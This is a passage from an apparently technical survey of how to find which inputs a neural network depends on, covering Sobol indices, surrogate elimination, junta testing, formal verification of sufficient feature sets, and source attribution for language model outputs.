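A feature's *total Sobol index* is the error from withholding that feature alone, divided by the variance of f. Here it is 1 for x1 and 0.2 for x2, which add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction x1x2. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* had used shuffling scores for RFE. *MDA for random forests* (2021) argues that, to find a small predictive set, RFE should instead discard the feature with the smallest total Sobol index at each step, since the index is the share of explained variance lost by removing that feature. On ozone and HIV data, RFE selected features more efficiently with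 an estimate of this index than with the usual shuffling score. Those experiments used real labels, but the index is defined the same way for a network's outputs.

Using the network's outputs in place of real labels removes two difficulties. The outputs contain no noise, so the lowest achievable risk with all the features is zero. The network can also label any unlabelled or invented input, so the surrogate can have far more training examples than the network did. Using the outputs also stops elimination from keeping features that the network failed to use. In the earlier example, where the label is x1 + x2 but poor training produced f(x) = x1, elimination keeps x2 when run on the labels but removes it when run on the outputs.

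A badly trained surrogate can only understate how well the retained features determine the output, because any surrogate's mean squared error is at least E[Var(f(X) | X_S)]. A low error therefore proves that these features nearly determine the output, but a high error is inconclusive because a better surrogate might have done well with the same features. Suppose that f and the surrogate both produce probabilities, and the surrogate's mean squared error on 10,000 fresh inputs is 0.010. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true error is below about 0.022 with 95% confidence. If elimination compares 1,000 surrogates on the same inputs, the margin added to each measured error must grow from 0.012 to 0.022 to cover all of them at once.

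### Copies and weak dependence

New labels do not help in the copied-feature example, where f(x) = x1. Elimination may still discard x1 and keep its copy, x2.

The remedy is to change the inputs. Nothing prevents us from drawing x1 and x2 independently and running f on combinations that never occur in the data. Withholding x1 then leaves an error of 1, and withholding x2 leaves an error of 0. With independent features, no surrogate is necessary for this single-feature test. Draw an input X, make a second input X′ by redrawing feature j alone, and use

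E[Var(f(X) | all features except j)] = ½ E[(f(X) − f(X′))²].

This is half the shuffling score, with the network's outputs as the labels. A single pair of inputs that differ only in the feature but produce different outputs proves that f functionally depends on that feature. But the size of the score describes f's behaviour on a distribution that the experimenter invented.

A harder problem is that trained networks usually depend a little on everything. Suppose that

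f(x) = x1 + 0.01(x2 + … + x101),

with independent features of variance 1. The set of features on which f depends has 101 members, and there is no noise to hide the small ones. Yet x1 alone predicts the output with an error of 0.01, about 1% of its variance. For most purposes the useful answer is x1, but this is a choice of tolerance and not a discovery about f.

The tolerance should also limit the total error, not the rise at each step as in risk-RFE. Withholding any one of the small features adds only 0.0001 to the error. If there were 10,000 of them, a threshold of 0.001 per step would let elimination discard them all, even though together they account for half the variance of the output.

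### Testing whether a function depends on only k inputs

A *k-junta* is a function that depends on at most k of its n inputs. In junta testing, an algorithm chooses values for the inputs, observes the function's outputs, and decides whether the function is a k-junta. Each evaluation is called a query, and the aim is to use as few as possible.

A small number of queries cannot settle whether a function is exactly a k-junta, because the function might depend on an extra input for only one rare combination of input values. The test therefore only has to distinguish k-juntas from functions that are *ε-far* from them, meaning that they differ from every k-junta on at least a fraction ε of the possible combinations. It must answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 in both cases, and repeating it makes errors rarer.

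The test in Blais's *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally* (2009) relies on the fact that if f(x) and f(y) differ, f must depend on at least one of the features in which x and y differ. A binary search can find such a feature. Suppose x and y differ in eight features, and a hybrid input takes the first four from y and the rest from x. If the hybrid's output differs from f(x), f depends on at least one of the first four. Otherwise its output equals f(x) and so differs from f(y), which means f depends on at least one of the last four. Two more queries narrow the four down to one.

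The full test runs as follows:

1. Divide the features at random into a large number of blocks, which depends on k and ε but not on n.
2. Draw a random input x, and make a second input by redrawing every feature outside the blocks found so far.
3. If the two outputs differ, use binary search to find a block containing a feature that matters, and add it to the blocks found.
4. Repeat for 12(k + 1)/ε rounds. Reject if the search has found more than k blocks, and accept otherwise.

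Grouping the features into blocks keeps the binary search short no matter how many features there are. Blais proved that a function far from every k-junta is very probably also far from every function that depends on only k blocks, so searching for blocks instead of features loses little. The test uses on the order of k/ε + k log k queries in total.

For a classifier of 28 × 28 images the blocks are unnecessary, because there are only 784 pixels. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the test takes 1,320 rounds of two queries each, plus about ten queries for each of at most 11 searches, or roughly 2,750 queries in all. This takes far less computation than retraining a network hundreds of thousands of times. A rejection proves that the network depends on more than k features, because the test has found k + 1 separate blocks that each contain at least one such feature.

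Blais's bound on the number of queries is close to the best possible, and it is optimal when ε is constant, according to *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (Tal and Yuan, 2026). For very small ε, *Classes Testable with $O(1/\epsilon)$ Queries for $\epsilon$ Below an $n$-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) reduces the number of queries needed from the order of k/ε to the order of 1/ε.

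### What "far from" means for a real network

Blais's theorem holds for any feature distributions, as long as the features are independent. An image with independent pixels is random noise, so a classifier counts as "far" only if it is far on noise. If an image classifier assigns nearly all noise to the same class, it is close to a constant function on that distribution. The test may then accept the classifier even with k = 0, although the classifier uses hundreds of pixels on real photographs.

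The test also has no guarantee for functions that are close to a k-junta without being one, which would include most trained networks with a few dominant inputs. Suppose the features in the earlier function with 100 small weights are standard normal, and the network answers "yes" when the output is positive. Its answers agree with the sign of x1 on about 97% of inputs. But once the test has found x1, redrawing the other 100 features changes the answer in about 4.5% of rounds. With k = 1 and ε = 0.1 there are 240 rounds, so the test will almost certainly find a second feature and reject. The rejection is correct, but it doesn't show that one feature nearly determines the answer.

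*Tolerant* testing addresses this by distinguishing functions within ε₁ of some k-junta from functions at least ε₂ from all of them. It seems to be much harder. Tal and Yuan report that a tester that fixes all its queries in advance needs a number of queries exponential in √k. If later queries may depend on earlier answers, the best known tester needs a number roughly exponential in the cube root of k. Even with ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.49, nobody has found a substantially better tester of this kind or proved that the number of queries must grow faster than any polynomial in k.

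Tal and Yuan proved that a quantum computer needs only polynomially many queries in a setting where an ordinary computer needs at least k to a power proportional to log k. In that setting, even the functions that count as close agree with a k-junta only slightly more often than chance. The quantum tester's running time is still exponential in k, so it is not yet practical.

Most of this theory concerns functions with discrete outputs, such as a predicted class. Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals*, extended it to real-valued functions of independent standard normal inputs. They measure distance by the average absolute difference and allow each query to return a slightly wrong value, as a computer with limited precision does. Their test takes about (k log k)/ε queries, ignoring smaller factors, and never rejects a true k-junta. Query errors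 must be smaller than about ε/k². The paper leaves tolerant testing as an open problem.

They also have to assume that the function's values are not too large. Otherwise, a function could be far from every k-junta on average because of enormous values in a tiny region that the test would almost never sample. Similarly, if a network ignores a feature except when a rare pattern appears in the others, a few thousand random queries will probably miss the dependence. Ruling out such a dependence requires looking inside the network.

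### Proving that a set of inputs is enough

A formal verifier is a program that uses a network's weights to determine whether any input in a given range produces a specified kind of output. A "no" result applies to every input in the range, including those nobody would think to test.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, used such a program to find sufficient sets, which, held at their values in a particular input, keep the decision unchanged whatever the other features are. The method is backward elimination with a proof at each step:

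1. Start with every feature held at its value.
2. Free one more feature, and ask the verifier whether any values of the free features change the decision.
3. If none do, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again and keep it in the set.
4. Go to the next feature, until each has had one turn.

The word and pixel removal in earlier experiments tested a single replacement for each removed input, whereas this method covers all of them.

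One pass is enough, because if freeing a feature could change the decision, it still could after more features are freed. The final set is therefore *subset-minimal*, meaning that removing any feature from it makes it insufficient.

Suppose a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 outputs "yes" when the score 2x1 + x2 + x3 exceeds 1.5. At the input (1, 1, 1), the score is 4. The verifier must find the lowest score that the free features can produce.

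| Order of deletion | Features freed | Lowest score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | 2 | x1 stays free |
| | x1 and x2 | 1 | Keep x2 |
| | x1 and x3 | 1 | Keep x3 |
| x2, x3, x1 | x2 | 3 | x2 stays free |
| | x2 and x3 | 2 | x3 stays free |
| | all three | 0 | Keep x1 |

One order ends with x2 and x3, and the other with x1 alone. Both sets are subset-minimal, and both proofs are correct. The network functionally depends on all three inputs, so neither set includes everything it uses. When freed features are called irrelevant, as they often are, this can only mean that they are unnecessary while the kept features hold their values.

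The method does guarantee that the network's decision functionally depends on each feature it keeps. It keeps a feature only when the verifier has found an input that changes the decision. In the last row of the table, that input is (0, 0, 0). Restoring x1 to 1 gives (1, 0, 0), which scores 2 and returns the decision to "yes". Restoring a kept feature always returns the decision to the original one, because the verifier has already proved that the other free features cannot change it on their own. The inputs before and after restoration differ only in the kept feature but lead to different decisions, which proves the dependence.

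This resolves the copied-feature example if the verifier may vary x1 and x2 separately, because the method then frees x2 and keeps x1 regardless of which it tests first. The set never includes a feature that the network ignores.

### Network sizes and running times

Ignatiev and colleagues verify a ReLU network exactly by translating it into linear constraints plus a yes-or-no variable for each unit, which records whether the unit is active. A solver then searches over these variables. With 20 units there are up to about a million combinations, and each extra unit doubles that maximum, although good solvers rule out most combinations without trying them.

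The networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units. On 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features, finding a subset-minimal set took less than a second on average. The sets contained 60.5% of the features on average, and for some inputs they contained every feature.

The method took about 53 seconds per image for networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, and it kept 64% of the 784 pixels on average. Here too, the pixels it kept depended on the order in which it tried to free them. When it went from the top left to the bottom right, it kept mostly the bottom of the image, because those pixels came last. Starting with pixels far from the centre gave a different set for the same network and image.

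Requiring the decision to hold for every possible image is very demanding. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) let each freed pixel change only by a limited amount, such as 5% of its range. It also freed first the pixels that least affected the network's confidence when altered alone. For a network that classifies the ten digits, this ordering reduced the average set of fixed pixels from 294 with a random order to 181.

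The result depends strongly on how much the pixels are allowed to change. For one image of a zero, no change of up to 1% in any of the pixels could alter the decision, so the method would let every pixel vary and keep none. This doesn't mean that the network ignores the image, because larger changes weren't covered. A claim that certain inputs are sufficient has to state the range of changes it covers.

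Wu and colleagues used an exact verifier for small networks and a faster approximate one for large ones. The approximate verifier never certifies a false claim, but it sometimes fails to certify a true one, and the method then keeps the feature. The resulting set is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary, and keeping a feature for this reason doesn't prove that the network depends on it. On the ten-digit network, the approximate verifier increased the average set from 181 pixels to 331.

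| Network | ReLU units | Change allowed | Verifier | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues, two digits | 15 or 20 | Any | Exact | 53 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues, ten digits | 20 | 5% | Exact | 175 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues, larger digit network | 50,960 | 3% | Approximate | 31 minutes |
| Wu and colleagues, larger traffic-sign network | 106,416 | 3% | Approximate | 2.4 hours |

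The proofs take much more computation than heuristics but can be worth it. Wu and colleagues compared their VeriX sets with those from Anchors, a method that looks for nearly sufficient sets by sampling. They overlaid each of 100 Anchors explanations for digits and 100 for traffic signs with 1,000 other images from the same dataset. Only 37 of the digit explanations and 15 of the traffic sign explanations preserved the decision every time. The comparison is a little unfair to Anchors, because these overlays can change pixels far more than the 5% or 0.5% that the VeriX proofs cover.

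### Why the smallest set is harder to find

Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Finding a subset-minimal set takes one verification per feature. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder because it requires checking many candidate sets, each for whether any values of the other features change the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues note that this problem is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a class generally believed to be harder than NP. Their solver ran out of time on three of the 12 tabular datasets and found no smallest set for any digit image within an hour.

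The smallest sets were usually only slightly smaller. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, the average set shrank from 11.4 features to 9.4, while the time to find one rose from 0.06 seconds to 2.9.

It is NP-hard to decide whether a network depends on any of its inputs, even when the network has only one hidden layer of ReLU units. This follows from a result in *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025), which proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a network outputs 0 on every binary input. The networks in the paper have no bias terms and always output 0 when all the inputs are 0, so they are constantly 0 exactly when they depend on none of their inputs. Czumaj and Sohler made the problem easier by accepting approximate answers. Their test samples the network's weights, and the number of weights it reads does not grow with the network. It covers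 functions that are nearly constant, but they leave open how to test for juntas, which are functions that depend on only a few inputs.

For a small network, an exact verifier could check whether two copies of the network, given the same inputs except for feature j, can produce outputs that differ by more than some amount δ. If it proves they can't, then changing feature j alone never changes the output by more than δ for any input in the chosen range. The user sets δ, and so decides how weak a dependence to ignore. But the verifier has to handle twice as many units and a whole range of inputs instead of the surroundings of one image, so this would probably be feasible only for much smaller networks than those in the table.

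### Progress since 2024

Recent work mostly reduces the computation needed for each verification or the number of verifications. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes a method that finds smaller sets than VeriX in less time. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge units that behave alike to form a much smaller network, whose output ranges contain the original network's outputs. Any set that is sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original. If a set fails the check, the method splits some of the merged units and checks again.

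Computing the range of each output score can prove that a set of features is sufficient without any search. In one published example, a network with three inputs produces scores of 15 and 46 for two classes at the input (0, 1, 1). If the last two features are fixed and the first varies between 0 and 1, carrying the lowest and highest possible values through each layer gives ranges of 15 to 22 for one class and 46 to 55 for the other. The ranges do not overlap, so the decision cannot change. In deep networks, these ranges quickly become too wide to prove anything, which is one reason approximate verifiers keep unnecessary features. Bassan and colleagues report that their method finds much smaller sets in less time than earlier verification methods, and that the sets from heuristic methods were usually not sufficient.

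*FAME* (2026) uses certified linear bounds to free many features at once, so one calculation can replace many separate checks.

Another approach is to choose a network that is easier to explain. A neural additive model processes each feature with a separate small network and adds up the outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes subset-minimal sets from smallest ones for these models. The three-input example is additive, and it shows why the smallest set is easy to find. The score can fall by up to 2.5 before the answer changes. Freeing x1 can lower it by 2, and freeing x2 or x3 can lower it by 1 each. If we free the features with the smallest possible falls first, we can free x2 and x3, which lowers the score by at most 2. Freeing x1 as well could lower it by 4, which is enough to change the answer. So x1 alone is the smallest sufficient set, and sorting the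 three possible falls is enough to prove it.

This argument fails when features interact, because the effect of freeing one feature then depends on which others are free. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows that finding the smallest sets can remain tractable if the interactions are few and their overlap is limited. Ordinary deep networks lack this structure, so these results do not make existing ones easier to explain.

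### Sparse surrogates for language models

Language models are far too large for exact verification, but surrogates need only queries. The features are usually *sources*, pieces of the text that the model received, such as sentences, and the output is the probability that the model assigns to its original response. *ContextCite* (2024) fits a surrogate for one response at a time. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure:

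1. Make many shortened versions of the context, keeping each source at random with a fixed probability.
2. Run the model once on each version and record the probability of the original response.
3. Convert each probability p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a Lasso that predicts the logit from which sources were present. Each source's weight is its score.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which uses the same procedure for individual tokens, explains that logits suit a linear model better because they can take any value, whereas probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

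The method applies elimination to a model's outputs, using a well-chosen input distribution. Each source is included or left out independently at random, so no source is a copy of another in the surrogate's data, even if two sentences say the same thing. A small sample still contains chance correlations, but not the strong ones that make the Lasso unreliable on ordinary data.

Removing each source once takes as many queries as there are sources. A Lasso can use fewer if only a few sources affect a given response, an assumption called sparsity. If s of the d sources matter, it needs on the order of s log d queries. For five relevant sources out of 200, this is about 26, ignoring constants.

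*ContextCite* checked the assumption on Llama-3-8B's responses to 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, one of news articles to summarise and one of questions to answer. For each sentence of a response, it removed each source in turn and counted those whose removal changed the sentence's probability by at least a factor of two. Usually only a few did. It also measured the surrogate's root mean squared error for different numbers of queries, and found that a small number was enough for a faithful surrogate. These results are averages, so they do not guarantee a good surrogate for any particular response.

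### Interactions between sources

A linear surrogate cannot represent redundancy exactly. Suppose two sentences each contain the answer to a question, and the model's score is 1 if at least one is present and 0 if neither is. Removing either sentence from the full context leaves the score at 1, so a test that removes one sentence at a time assigns both an importance of 0. If each sentence is independently present with probability 1/2, the best linear surrogate gives both a weight of 1/2, which correctly shows that both can matter, but its mean squared error is 1/16, a third of the score's variance.

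The missing third is an interaction. *SPEX* (2025) represents interactions with a Fourier expansion. Let uᵢ be 1 if source i is absent and −1 if it is present. The score in this example is then

F = 3/4 − u1/4 − u2/4 − u1u2/4.

Every function of which sources are present has a unique expansion of this kind, with one term for each subset of the sources. When each source is present with probability 1/2, the expansion also gives the elimination error for any set of sources:

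E[Var(F | retained sources)] = sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that involve a withheld source.

Withholding the first sentence leaves an error of 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, and withholding both leaves 3/16, which is the whole variance. Once the coefficients are known, elimination can compare sets of sources without running the model again. The same sum appears in junta testing. Tal and Yuan note that, for a function whose values are 1 and −1, the distance to the nearest function of the retained features is between a quarter of the sum and the full sum.

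The obstacle is the number of terms, which is about a million for 20 sources and a 302-digit number for 1,000. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that an earlier framework for computing interactions could not go beyond about 20 features, while *SPEX* reached about 1,000. *SPEX* assumes that only a few coefficients are large and finds them with a modified sparse Fourier algorithm.

The original algorithm failed on every problem in *SPEX*. The modified version does not yet have a theoretical analysis, so *SPEX* does not prove that the modified version finds the right interactions. With the Fourier expansion, small errors in the model's outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients, while expansions based on whether all the sources in a group are present can magnify such errors.

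A user can measure any surrogate's error on fresh queries, and a low error is good evidence that the surrogate is accurate for contexts with sources removed at random, whether or not the sparsity assumption holds. If there are 1,000 sources and each is present with probability 1/2, nearly every query contains between 430 and 570 of them. The complete context that produced the response will essentially never be among the queries, so a surrogate can have a low average error and still be wrong about that context.
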